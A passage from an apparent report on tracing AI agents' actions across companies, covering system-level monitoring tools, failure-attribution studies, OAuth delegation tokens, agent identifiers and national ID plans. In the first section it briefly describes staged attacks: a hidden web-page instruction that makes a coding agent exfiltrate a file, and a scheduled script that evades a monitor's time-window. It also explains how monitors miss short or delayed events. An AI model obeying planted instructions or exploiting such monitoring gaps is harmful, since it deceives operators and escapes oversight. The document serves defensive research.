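Recording at the level of the operating system can catch what the framework misses, because every program has to use the operating system to open a file or a network connection. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this on Linux without changing the agent. The tool reads the agent's messages to the model before they are encrypted and the model's responses after they are decrypted. It also records which programs start, which files they open and which servers they contact. It then links each response to later events by checking whether the agent started the program, whether the event came within about half a second, and whether file names or commands match those in the response.

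In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. The monitoring tool AgentSight recorded 521 events, merged them into 37 and captured the whole sequence from the web page to the transfer. It slowed three coding tasks by an average of 2.9%.

The half-second limit is a weakness. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an agent install a script for the computer's scheduler to run every hour. An hour later, the scheduler ran the script, which opened a connection to an attacker. The agent had stopped by then and hadn't started the scheduler, so AgentSight's method could not trace the connection to the agent. AgentLoupe labels each file the agent writes, and any program that opens the file takes on the label. This let it trace the connection back to the original request. It also linked two sessions after an agent in the first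 planted an instruction in a file that the second read. The tool slowed work by 4.5% to 8%. Both cases were staged, however, and its developers haven't measured how often a label spreads to unrelated activity or fails to spread when it should.

Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, are more cautious about such links. They keep what the agent reported separate from what the machine recorded, and label any link between the two as an inference. If several programs could have carried out a command, their tool makes no link. It can still link a command to the wrong program if it misses the real one and finds only one other that fits. The version they tested takes samples at regular intervals instead of recording every event, so it can miss short programs. It caught programs that ran for about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 trials when it sampled every 20 milliseconds, and in none when it sampled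 every 500 milliseconds.

Wong and Chen's tool also slowed work by 62% to 409%, far more than the other two. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Wong and Chen tested programs that constantly wrote files and started other programs, while AgentSight's tests included long waits for a model. An operator might accept the slower tool during an investigation but probably wouldn't leave it running all day.

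All three tools record only what happens on the machine where they run. On the operator's computer, they could show the connection to Virginia but not what happened there or in Singapore. They are most useful when the operator cooperates and the agent has worked through a shell, as many coding agents do.

### How well logs identify the failing step

The accuracy figures given earlier for finding the decisive error come from a set of logs that Zhang, Yin and colleagues published in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). The set contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours between them labelling the agent and step at fault, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best accuracy by AI models at the time was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. Models have improved a lot since then, but the logs limit what they can achieve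 because they contain the agents' outputs without the inputs. Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably find the cause from outputs alone in at least 21% of the cases.

Chen and colleagues measured how missing log data affects AI models' ability to find the error in a failed run. They collected 220 failed runs from three systems with full inputs and settings, had experts label them, and then removed parts of the logs before giving the logs to the models. The models also received the correct answer to each task.

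| What the log contained | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No system settings or design | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Better records nearly doubled the chance of finding the right step. Rerunning the failed system from a suspected step, to test whether a change would have prevented the failure, raised that chance to 33%. This is rarely possible across companies, since a company can't expect its supplier to restore last month's database and cancel the order again. The study's models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably score higher in every row.

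A log can contain the answer even when a model scores low at finding it. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small models as they read the 2025 transcripts. For one of them, Qwen 7B, the classifier found the failing step in 48% of the shorter transcripts, while the model's own answers were right in 14% at best. The specialised method in *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) was better at finding the step than model-based judging, and took 79% less time than the fastest judging method. Both better logs and better analysis of existing logs may therefore help.

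All these studies used the logs of one system, with every agent named and every step in order. A cross-border investigation starts with much less information, but one matching order number or login may be enough to find the operator.

### Storage, privacy and access

Text takes little space to store. In *MCPHunt* (2026), a test of agents that use several MCP servers, an average run took 12 turns and 63,200 tokens (pieces of words). At about four characters per token, that is roughly 250 kilobytes, much of it probably the same conversation sent again at each turn. A million such runs would fit on an ordinary hard disk. Operating system records are much larger. One of Wong and Chen's test programs produced 12 megabytes of them in under seven seconds.

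A full log can hold customers' messages, source code, passwords and any files the agent opened. Wong and Chen warn that such records are sensitive even when they never leave the machine. Tools that read traffic before encryption also collect any secret the agent sends to its model. Someone who steals the log may learn more than someone who breaks into a single system the agent used.

Operators can keep less data by having the tool that passes trace numbers between agents store a hash of the prompt, a short fingerprint computed from the text, instead of the prompt itself. The operator can later check whether a given prompt matches the hash, but can't recover a deleted prompt from it. The operator could therefore verify the manager's copy of the prompt if she had kept one, but couldn't tell whether the list of orders included addresses unless someone else had kept the list.

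The policy debate about these logs largely goes back to a 2024 proposal by Alan Chan and co-authors. Chan's summary of it, *Visibility into AI Agents*, argues that companies that run agents for users should keep activity logs, alongside agent identifiers and live monitoring, because these companies can see an agent's inputs and outputs and because some harm becomes recognisable only long afterwards. Logs of tool use would help show effects on outsiders, while logs of memory and reasoning could help explain a malfunction.

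Chan also warns that whoever holds the logs could use them for surveillance or sell personal data. One suggestion is to require logs only in high-stakes areas such as finance and law. Another is to record, in some cases, only that an agent used a tool. For the cancelled order, such a log would show a successful call to `cancel_order` but omit the order number, which is the detail everyone needs. A better compromise might be to keep identifiers such as order numbers long after deleting the conversation.

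Since 2024, the industry has adopted much of the technical side of activity logging. OpenTelemetry defines field names for agents, MCP defines names for trace IDs, and Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, notes that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code can already produce records with conversation, model and tool names. All of this is voluntary and mainly helps companies debug their own systems. Chan expected visibility to be much harder when users run agents on their own or rented computers, and it still is, because these users can switch logging off. The new standards also don't give outsiders a way to read an operator's log.

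## Passing a user's authority from one service to the next

The supplier's log of the cancelled order shows a login from Virginia, and the name on that login depends on whose credentials the request carried. If the agent had used the manager's password, a practice that NIST describes as common, the log would show her name. If the tool company used one key for all its customers, the log would show only the tool company, not the manager or the operator.

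Both arrangements work for canceling orders, but they make it hard to tell later who acted. A more useful credential would belong to the agent and record whose authority the agent was using.

### How an agent gets an access token

An access token is a string of characters that a program presents to a service to show that someone has authorised it. Most access tokens come from OAuth, a standard that lets a program reach a person's account at another company without the person's password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an online calendar that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline.

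*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent can use the same procedure. The manager logs in at a token server (called an "authorization server" in OAuth), usually in her browser, and approves the access the agent requests. The token server sends a code to the operator's software, which proves its own identity to the server and trades the code for an access token. The software never handles the manager's password. The paper also recommends keeping all credentials away from the language model, since a hidden instruction in something the model reads could cause it to reveal them.

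Many access tokens are lists of named fields with a digital signature, so a service can check whether anyone has altered them. Others are meaningless strings, so the service has to look up what they stand for on the token server.

The manager's token gets the agent as far as the tool server in Virginia, which still has to reach the database in Singapore. The tool server should trade that token for a new one issued for the supplier. Kasselman and colleagues advise against forwarding the original token. If it were forwarded, anyone who stole it at either company might be able to use it at both.

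### Impersonation, delegation and token exchange

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is the standard for such trades. It distinguishes two results. In impersonation, the new token gives the agent some of the manager's rights, and the receiving service cannot tell the agent from the manager. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the service can see that it is acting for the manager. Impersonation can be legitimate, and a token server can limit it to a narrow task or a single use, but it leaves the supplier with the same misleading log as a borrowed password would.

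An exchange that produces delegation has four steps:

1. The agent's software sends the token server a token that represents the manager (the subject token) and one that represents the agent (the actor token). It can also name the service it wants to reach and the permissions it needs.
2. The token server checks that both tokens are valid. It should also check which program is making the request, although the standard leaves this to whoever runs the server.
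3. The token server decides whether this agent may act for this manager. The manager's token can include a field called `may_act` that names the agent, or the server can apply rules of its own.
4. The token server returns a new token, with its type and usually its lifetime in seconds.

Without an actor token, the exchange can only produce impersonation. Even with one, whether the new token names both parties depends on the token server's policy. A company can therefore use token exchange everywhere and still have logs that show only the manager.

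Suppose for now that the operator, the tool company and the supplier all trust the same token server. The agent's token for the tool server could look like this, with the names shortened:

```
{
  "iss": "token-server",
  "aud": "tool-server-virginia",
  "sub": "manager-lisbon",
  "act": { "sub": "ordering-agent" },
  "scope": "orders:read orders:cancel",
  "exp": 1791797400
}
```

The fields give the issuer, the service that may accept the token, the user, the agent acting for her, the permissions, and the expiry time in seconds since 1970. If the server had signed the token without the `act` line, it would be an impersonation token.

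Now suppose that the ordering agent starts a temporary sub-agent to carry out the cancellation. The sub-agent makes its own exchange and receives a token with one actor inside another:

```
{
  "iss": "token-server",
  "aud": "tool-server-virginia",
  "sub": "manager-lisbon",
  "act": {
    "sub": "cancellation-subagent",
    "act": { "sub": "ordering-agent" }
  },
  "scope": "orders:cancel",
  "exp": 1791797400
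}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and the most deeply nested is the earliest. When the tool server exchanges this token for one that the supplier accepts, the tool server becomes the outermost actor. The supplier then receives the names of the manager, the tool server, the sub-agent and the ordering agent in a single signed token, so it would not need to ask the tool company which customer had used the login.

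However, the standard requires the supplier to consider only the token's main fields and the current actor when deciding whether to allow the cancellation. The token lists earlier actors only for information. This is sensible because a supplier shouldn't grant access to its database just because a trusted name appears somewhere in the token's history. But a company that doesn't use the earlier names to grant access may not store them either.

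The earlier names are also only as reliable as the exchanges that produced them, because the token server signs the whole token but may have copied the history from the token it received. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that RFC 8693 allows nested actors without setting common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating the path. One token server may keep the full history while another drops it, and both will issue valid tokens. They define six ways of handling the path, some of which disclose all of it and some only part.

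An exchange also leaves the old token valid, and the standard has no general way to cancel the new token when the old one is cancelled. If the manager withdraws her permission, tokens further along the path may keep working until they expire. The tokens in the standard's examples last between a minute and an hour, which keeps this delay short.

### A delegation that the user signs

Under RFC 8693, a service relies on the token server's assertion that the manager authorised the agent. South and colleagues want the user to sign the delegation herself. A service should then be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has allowed the action.

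The framework uses three tokens. The first is an ID token from a login provider, which carries information about the user and is already used on many websites. The second, an agent-ID token, describes the agent and can contain anything from a bare identifier to details of its abilities and limits. The third is a delegation token, which the user signs and which refers to the other two, for instance by including a hash of each. It states what the agent may do and when the permission ends, and it can include an address where services report what the agent did. The user must first log in and register the agent with the provider, though a vendor could register it automatically when the user creates it.

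The user's signature is the main benefit for attribution. If a manager denies having authorised the agent, her signature is evidence that she did, and it also supports her case if the operator let the agent exceed the authority she granted. The signature is weaker evidence if the operator's software holds her signing key and signs whenever she clicks "continue".

South and colleagues also ask how a user can specify what the agent may do. They distinguish tasks, such as "cancel the duplicate order", from resources, such as a particular folder or database table. They recommend rules about resources as the foundation, because ordinary software can enforce them exactly, whereas a model may interpret a plain-language instruction differently from the person who wrote it. An AI model could translate the user's wishes into such rules for her to check. If she had to approve every unusual action instead,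 she would soon click through without reading.

In the case of the cancelled order, the permission `orders:cancel` in the tokens above covers the Vietnamese order as well as the duplicates, so every check would have passed. If the permission had been limited to orders for the Portuguese warehouse, the database would have rejected the cancellation. But the supplier's system would have to support permissions that narrow, and someone would have to think of the limit beforehand. South and colleagues set out a design but left for later work how reliably a model can translate wishes into rules.

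### Group drafts and individual proposals

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the standards behind most of this. Anyone can submit a draft to it, and a draft lapses after six months unless its author renews it. Working groups adopt some drafts, develop them as their own, and may eventually publish them as standards. RFC 8693 has been through this process, but most of the new work on agents has not.

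At a meeting of the IETF's OAuth group on 1 June 2026, George Fletcher reported finding 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months (*Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03*, 2026). He had used Claude to search for them and still found there were too many for one person to read. A chair replied that existing group documents would take priority, and that a new draft would need visible interest and people willing to deploy it.

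Of the drafts written specifically for agents, the one by Kasselman and colleagues has got furthest. They work for companies that include OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta, which sells login systems. They propose very little that is new and mostly show how to combine existing standards. In their design, every agent gets one identifier and short-lived credentials tied to it. Access tokens identify the agent in the `client_id` field and the user in `sub`. Companies keep tamper-evident logs of their authorisation decisions, detailed enough to reconstruct a task across services. By 9 September, the IETF's WIMSE group, which works on identities for running programs, or "workloads", had adopted the draft. It continues there under a new name, so its wording may change.

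The adoption did not settle every objection. IETF notes of the WIMSE group's July meeting record support from several participants, but one opposed adoption at that stage because the draft mixed up definitions, and another asked the group to separate agents from workloads. A third doubted that an agent with only a client name and a password, which is how many small agents run, counts as a workload.

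Other working group drafts supply parts that agents could use. The OAuth group's *Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* covers tokens that pass from one company to another, and its *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* does the same for companies that trust a common login provider. Both were unfinished in July. WIMSE's own draft on workload credentials was then in its last review within the group, and the hope was to finish it before the San Francisco meeting in the autumn.

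The actor-chain proposal by Prasad and colleagues and McGuinness's *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026) are both individual proposals. McGuinness's addresses the lack of a consistent way to describe who is acting for whom. For example, RFC 8693 puts the agent in `act`, while Kasselman and colleagues put it in `client_id`. An investigator who compares logs from two companies may therefore have to look in different fields for the same agent.

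At the June meeting, Fletcher argued that `sub` and `act` are not enough to represent agents. Dick Hardt, who edited the core OAuth 2.0 standard, went further and said OAuth lacked the right foundation for the job. He pointed to three deployments of AAuth, a separate protocol. Pieter Kasselman thought both kinds of work were needed, on different timescales, and warned that replacing the underlying infrastructure could take nearly a decade. For the next few years, tracing will probably have to rely on companies' existing OAuth systems, with some of the gaps filled.

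### One program or one running copy

The `act` field in the example contains "ordering-agent". If the operator in Dublin runs 400 copies of that agent at once, the name could refer to either the program or the copy that handled the manager's request.

OAuth was designed to identify programs. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile*, explains that an agent platform therefore registers one client identifier and runs many agents under it, so services that receive its tokens cannot distinguish one session from another. These services include MCP servers, which use OAuth for access control. The supplier could use such a token to find the Dublin operator, but could not tell the operator which of the 400 runs to look for, or block one misbehaving run without blocking the other 399.

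McGuinness proposes a separate identifier for each running copy of an agent. The identifier stays the same while that copy runs, even if its cryptographic keys change. The platform must not reuse it for another copy while anyone may still need it for an audit. When the agent acts for a user, the identifier goes into the `act` field. The platform can add the name of the agent's main model, but an agent may send single steps to other models, so the name does not prove which model picked the Vietnamese order. A platform that adopts the scheme must supply the identifier with nearly every token request, because otherwise a copy could leave it out and look like an ordinary client.

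*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a proposal from an Anthropic employee, likewise gives each agent on a platform an identifier that the platform never reassigns. Both proposals are individual drafts.

One proposal at WIMSE's July meeting dealt with sub-agents that use the credentials of the agent that started them, so that every request appears to come from the parent. If a sub-agent cancels an order, the log shows the parent, and an investigator may search the parent's run for a decision the sub-agent made. Under McGuinness's scheme, each sub-agent presents its own identifier when it exchanges a token, and the parent's name stays in the chain, so a compromised agent could not hide by starting new ones.

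How far the identifier can be trusted depends on who vouches for it. In the simplest version, the platform vouches for it from its own records. McGuinness also allows for evidence from secure hardware, or from an independent party such as a customer that runs agents on someone else's platform. The platform's records are enough to find the right run if its operator is honest, but they are weak evidence when the operator is under suspicion.

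The distinction was still under discussion in the autumn. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the OAuth and WIMSE groups held a joint session in San Francisco on the assumptions behind client identifiers. She worries that if several services can recognise the same agent, they may be able to piece together its user's illness, job search or finances. She adds that someone with authority to act need not always reveal who granted it.

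An identifier that lasts for one task reveals less in this way than a permanent one. RFC 8693 also lets a token server use a pseudonym for the user. The supplier would then have a string that only the token server could connect to the manager, so an investigator would also need the token server's records.

### Companies without a common token server

The example so far has relied on one token server that everyone trusts. A manager's employer, an operator in Dublin, a tool company in Virginia and a supplier in Singapore are more likely to each run their own token server, or to rent them from different vendors.

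The OAuth group's draft on chaining handles this with an extra step. As Kasselman and colleagues describe it, the agent's software requests a grant from its current token server. The grant is a signed statement addressed to the other company's token server. The software presents it there and gets an access token for the service it needs to use. This works if the second token server already accepts statements from the first. Large companies can arrange that with their main software suppliers, but a parts supplier probably can't arrange it with thousands of customers who use various agents.

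In *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, an individual problem statement, Reece (2026) separates the problem of getting another company's public key, which software can do automatically, from that of knowing whom the key belongs to. The supplier could download a key from the Dublin operator's website and use it to check a signature, but the key would not prove that a company of that name exists in Dublin. Someone has to establish the link between the key and the company at first contact. After that, the companies can rely on the link and even change keys without having to establish it again. The same problem arises with agent identifiers when services have no earlier relationship.

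Reece also sees a conflict between speed and control. If the supplier asks the operator's token server to confirm every action, each call takes longer, and no action can be confirmed while that server is down. The operator also learns when and where its agent is working. If the supplier checks signatures without contacting the server, it may accept a permission that the manager has withdrawn. Reece would let the supplier check a stored list of withdrawn permissions, with a limit on how old the list may be. In August, Reece found no widely deployed system that could verify such a chain locally across companies, narrow authority at every step, and support both withdrawal and a joint audit.

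A token server can drop the earlier actors at any crossing. But each exchange also creates a record at the token server, which may survive when the agent's own log does not. In the example, Virginia's token server could show which grant it accepted from Dublin just before the cancellation, even if the supplier had stored only the tool server's name.

### Fixed keys and stolen tokens

Some services do not accept OAuth tokens. The supplier's database may be an old system that gives each business partner one fixed key. The agent can present a perfect chain of delegation in Virginia, but the tool server must use its own key in Singapore, so the chain ends there. Kasselman and colleagues call fixed API keys unsuitable for agents because the keys do not identify anyone, tend to last a long time and are hard to replace. They acknowledge that agents will sometimes have to exchange good credentials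 for whatever an older system accepts.

In that case, the tool company's records become essential. If the company logs the incoming token next to the outgoing request, it can still connect the cancellation to the manager and the ordering agent. It could also ask the supplier for a separate key for each customer, so the supplier's own log would at least identify the Dublin operator.

Stolen tokens cause a different error, in which the log gives a specific but wrong name. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, compares ordinary access tokens to cash because whoever holds one can usually use it. Anyone who uses a leaked credential, such as one of those OpenAI's agents collected in July 2026, appears in the log as its rightful owner. Delegation could make this worse, because a stolen copy of the token above would implicate both the manager and the ordering agent,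 and the extra detail would make the false record more convincing.

The usual remedy for token theft is to tie the token to a cryptographic key. The program must then prove with each request that it holds the key, so a copied token is useless by itself. OAuth's method for this, DPoP, doesn't help if the attacker controls the machine where the key is in use. The token server should also check who is asking for an exchange. If it skips this check, as RFC 8693 permits, a thief can trade one stolen token for others.

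Kasselman and colleagues also recommend transaction tokens for the steps inside one company's systems. Each token covers one transaction and its details. If the tool server's internal programs passed along a token for cancelling order 7743, a thief could not use it to cancel order 7744.

### Valid authority, used wrongly

None of these measures would have prevented the cancellation of the Vietnamese order. The manager had authorised the agent, the agent had permission to cancel orders, and every signature would have been genuine. The measures would also have failed if an attacker had planted a false instruction in the order list. Reece states that controls on delegated authority limit what an agent may do but do not stop it from misusing the authority it has. The chain of tokens would show quickly and reliably who was involved, but not why the agent chose that order.

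Tokens can catch one related mistake, in which an agent with general permission to cancel orders is tricked into cancelling another customer's order. Reece would have the receiving service check separately whether the agent may perform this kind of action and whether the user has a right to this particular order. In the earlier example, both conditions were met, so the request would have passed.

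Requiring a person's approval might have helped. Reece proposes that some permissions require a person to approve the specific action, including its target, just before it happens, and that no later agent be able to remove this condition. The receiving service would check the evidence of approval and accept it only once. Kasselman and colleagues similarly argue that a click in the agent's own window is not sufficient authorisation, and they want the token server to record the decision. Reece concedes that even a signed approval cannot prove what the person understood, so a manager who saw only an order number could still have approved the wrong cancellation.

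All of this also assumes that the agent can't reach the service any other way. An agent on the manager's laptop may hold a limited token but also have access to a browser already logged in to the ordering system as her. If it cancels the order through the browser, the token's limits don't apply and the supplier's log shows her name. Reece notes that no record can then prove that the agent didn't approve its own action. The operator could run the agent in an environment without her logins. The supplier could refuse agents that use a person's own credentials, but it would first have to recognise them as agents.

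## Agent identifiers and registers of responsible owners

Access tokens work best between companies that already have an arrangement with each other, but agents also visit services that have never dealt with their operators. Suppose the manager in Lisbon tells the ordering agent to quickly find the connectors that the factory in Vietnam still needs, and the agent tries the website of a distributor in Osaka. The distributor has no account for the manager or for the operator in Dublin, and it shares no token server with either. Its log shows the IP address of a rented computer and a user-agent string, a line of text that the visiting program sends to identify itself.

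Neither the user-agent string nor the IP address helps much in finding the operator. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that anyone can copy a user-agent string. An agent that works through a browser may also have to send the browser's usual string so that pages display properly. The IP address belongs to a cloud platform, which may rent it to someone else next month. If the agent places a false order, the distributor can block the IP address, but the agent can come back from another one.

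An agent identifier is a label that the agent presents to each service, usually backed by a digital signature. It lets the distributor recognise the same agent or operator on the next visit, even from a different computer. If someone has also recorded who is behind the label, the label can lead to a responsible person or company. Existing technology makes recognition fairly easy, but linking the label to a legal person is much harder because somebody has to check that link.

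### What an ID names and who issues it

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID made up of an identifier, which is a unique string, and attributes, which are any information attached to it. The identifier refers to an instance, which is roughly one chat session, with one user and one history of interaction. The paper compares the identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies a particular plane and leads to its maintenance record. A label for the whole system would be too coarse, because two instances of the same system can behave differently if their users gave them different instructions or an attacker has hijacked one of them.

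The identifier they suggest combines a system number with an instance number. If the ordering agent were system 52 and the run that handled the manager's request were instance 90417, the identifier would be 52:90417. An ID could contain or link to attributes such as a system card (a document on the system's abilities and limits), a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. The user's identity could also be an attribute, but they would reserve it for high-stakes uses and might let only government authorities see it.

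The company that runs the agent for its users issues the ID, which in the example would be the Dublin operator. A saved session that the user reopens should probably count as the same instance and keep its old ID, since its past behaviour is still relevant. If the user asks for a different answer and continues from there, the new branch should get its own ID with a link to the old one. However, a user can combine two instances in a program of her own, or copy the text of one session into another, and the operator can't reliably record the connection.

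The distributor can rely on an ID only if nobody altered it in transit, its claimed author wrote it, and it belongs to the instance presenting it. Encryption in transit protects against alteration, and a digital signature protects against forgery. Preventing a genuine ID from being attached to the wrong agent requires a method of binding the ID to each message. The distributor must also trust the author, and no technical check can establish that trust.

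In one of the 2024 paper's scenarios, an agent malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums. The forums block its ID and report it to the company that runs it, which investigates and may shut the agent down. With ordinary API keys, each forum could block the agent only on its own site. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) add certificates, which are signed claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how much it may do without approval. They say issuers should be able to revoke certificates but leave open under what conditions. They also note that a claim about an agent's future behaviour may go out of date as the agent keeps running.

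### A signed web request, step by step

The most advanced technical work on identifying agents to strangers comes from an IETF working group called Web Bot Auth, and it is narrower than these proposals. The group is adapting HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), a general standard for signing chosen parts of a web request, for crawlers, agents and other automated visitors. Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google published the group's current draft, quoted above, in September 2026.

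Under that draft, the visit to Osaka would go as follows:

1. The operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and publishes the public key, which anyone can use to check them. The public key goes into a list at a fixed place on the operator's own website.
2. When the agent requests a page, the operator's software puts together a short text containing the name of the distributor's site, the web address of the key list, the time of signing and an expiry time. It signs this text with the private key and adds the result to the request.
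3. The distributor's server reads the web address and fetches the key list over an encrypted connection, unless it has a recent copy. It picks the key whose fingerprint matches the one in the request.
4. The server rebuilds the short text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. If they match and the signature has not expired, the server can record the visit under that web address.

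The signed request might look like this, with long values shortened:

```
GET /connectors/stock
Host: distributor-osaka
Signature-Agent: sig1="(web address of the operator's key list)"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1793000000; expires=1793000300;
    keyid="pK7x..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:k2Qb...:
```

The brackets in the fourth line list the parts the signature covers. `@authority` is the name of the site the agent is visiting, and the two times are five minutes apart. The distributor doesn't need to know the operator in advance, exchange a password with it or ask a central office for permission.

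The identifier is the web address, not the key, so the operator can replace its keys regularly and remain recognisable by publishing each new key before removing the old one. Until the server has fetched the list and found a matching key, the web address is unverified, and the draft forbids services from basing any policy on it. If the operator's website is down, the distributor may still be able to check the signature with a key it already has, but under the draft it can attribute the request to the web address only if it had previously linked that key to the address.

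### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at a certain web address signed the listed parts of the request, which is all Meunier and Major claim it proves.

| Question for the distributor | Answer from a valid signature with the minimum coverage |
|---|---|
| Does the signer hold a key from this web address? | Yes |
| Is it the same party as last week? | It has a key from the same web address, which could have changed hands |
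| Did the signer ask for this page, in this form? | Not proved; the signature covers only the site's name |
| Did the signer send the request only once? | Not proved; someone could have replayed it before it expired |
| Which legal person runs the agent? | Unknown |
| Which user, running copy or model was involved? | Unknown |
| Did anyone authorise the agent to do this? | Unknown |
| Is the agent honest? | Unknown |

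If an operator signs only the minimum the draft requires, anyone who sees one signed request can reuse its signature for any other page or action on the same site until it expires. The draft recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours. To limit reuse, an operator can also sign the page, its query and the type of request, and a service can ask for a one-time number.

The signature covers the body of the request, where an order's details normally go, only if the agent sends a hash of the body and includes that hash in what it signs. The draft leaves this optional because most automated traffic only reads pages and has no body. For attribution, though, the body often matters most. Suppose the agent orders 5,000 connectors and the distributor's log shows 50,000. The minimum signature would be valid for either number, even if the distributor had changed the figure in its own log. An operator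 whose agents buy or cancel things should sign the body every time.

The evidence also weakens over time. A dispute may begin months after the visit, when the operator has removed the old key from its list. The distributor would then need its own copy of the list and a record of when it fetched it. The draft recommends that operators sign and date the list, which makes a saved copy more useful. But operators sign with the keys on the list, so the signatures can't prove that the operator's website served it. Only the encrypted connection showed that, and only to the distributor. An independent archive of key lists would be stronger evidence than either side's copy.

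If someone steals the private key, the thief's requests carry the operator's identifier. The operator can delete the key from its list, but services with a saved copy of the list will accept the key until they refresh their copy. The draft's sample list allows services to keep a copy for a day. The draft defines no way to revoke a key and no channel for warning services sooner.

### From a web address to a legal person

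The web address leads to a domain, but it may take several more steps to get from the domain to a company that a court could hold liable. The firm that sold the domain has a record of who pays for it, but the buyer may have given a false name. An ordinary website security certificate confirms only that its holder controls the domain.

The operator could publish its Irish company number or its Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that identifies companies in financial markets, next to its keys. But anyone can copy a company number onto a website, so the link between the company and the keys needs confirmation from the company or from somebody who has checked both. A certificate authority could inspect the company's papers and sign a certificate containing its name and its key. Alternatively, a public register could list each company's agents, so the distributor could look up the company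 by web address. The distributor can check a certificate without contacting anybody, but the certificate may be out of date. A register gives a current answer, but it has to be online, and whoever runs it learns which services are meeting which agents.

The quality of the checking matters more than the format. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them at all. A 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman found that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Dishonest operators have the most to gain from a certificate that is easy to get, so a register of agents with careless checks could mislead people more than having no register.

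The 2025 paper uses the term "identity binding" for the whole process of confirming someone's identity and then linking it to an agent or its actions. It compares this to car registration, where a licence plate leads to an owner through a registry. As with cars, the registered person is not necessarily to blame for everything that happens. The employee who used an agent, the manager who reviewed its work and their employer might each bear some responsibility, and a binding could name more than one of them. An agent could also be bound to an insurer that has agreed to pay for damage, which might help the distributor more than the name of a small operator with no money.

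An agent's identifier need not reveal its owner's name to everyone, just as a licence plate doesn't show the driver's name. An intermediary could hold the owner's identity and disclose it only when someone has a good reason to ask, much as internet providers disclose a customer's name in a criminal investigation. The distributor would know from the start that the agent has a real owner, but not who it is.

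One way to do this is to give the owner a different pseudonym at every service. The intermediary could compute each one from three inputs:

pseudonym = H(secret key, owner's number, service's name)

H is a keyed hash, a function whose output looks random to anyone without the key. The Dublin operator might appear as 7f3a in Osaka and as c91e in Singapore, so the two companies would find no match if they compared their logs. To identify the operator, the intermediary can repeat the calculation for each registered owner until it gets 7f3a. It would also sign a statement that the pseudonym belongs to someone on its register, because otherwise an agent could invent one. The rules could make misuse harder by requiring a court order, or by splitting the secret key between two organisations that must both agree. The paper on a Chinese identity scheme discussed earlier also makes tracing an agent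 to a definite person subject to due process.

Such pseudonyms lose one of the main benefits of the 2024 proposal. If the same agent defrauds ten distributors, they can no longer find this out by comparing IDs, and each has to apply to the intermediary. The intermediary also becomes an attractive target, because a leak would expose every owner at once. A government could also force the intermediary to identify owners who had done nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be allowed to ask for an identity and on what grounds. If the intermediary is in Ireland and the request comes from Japan, the answer also depends on the rules for obtaining evidence abroad.

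### Plans in Estonia and China

Estonia's government plans to develop "AI ID codes" that would let agents act for people and organisations in a way that others can verify and audit, according to Global Government Forum's *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities* (2026). In the government's announcement, *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*, Prime Minister Kristen Michal argues that it must be clear for whom an agent acts, with what rights, and who is ultimately responsible.

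The plan would combine an identifier with limits on authority. People may now have to give an assistant access to all their services and data. With the new identity, an owner could restrict an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment, or acting within a fixed financial limit. ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent's leash in the receiving system* mentions a draft register of agent codes, so the work has gone beyond the first announcement. But a draft register creates no duties, and the official announcement describes the identities as still to come. Estonia has an advantage because it already gives residents a national identification code and could link an agent's code to it. The distributor in Osaka would benefit only if foreign services could consult the register and an operator in Dublin could join it.

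China's internet regulator, state planning commission and industry ministry jointly issued national guidelines on agents on 8 May 2026. The guidelines are meant to standardise how agents are used and to encourage their development, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). In answers to reporters published the same day, the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (2026), named phone assistants and cloud-based agents among the products that had emerged in recent years.

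The guidelines treat agent identities mainly as a research topic. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on technology policy, describes a passage on research into an "intelligent internet", which covers registration platforms for agents, digital identities, declarations of what an agent can do, and common protocols. The passage seems to prepare for a registration system rather than require registration, though binding rules may follow. Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, a lawyer's overview of measures from July 2026, lists agents as one of three areas of new regulation and sees a move from broad principles to more detailed, operational rules.

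The two plans could produce quite different systems. The Estonian one begins with a person or company that gives an agent limited powers, while the Chinese research programme also covers the network through which agents would find and communicate with each other. If both countries build registers, a service that deals with agents from both will need to check two kinds of identity, unless the governments agree to recognise each other's identities.

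### How many agents identify themselves

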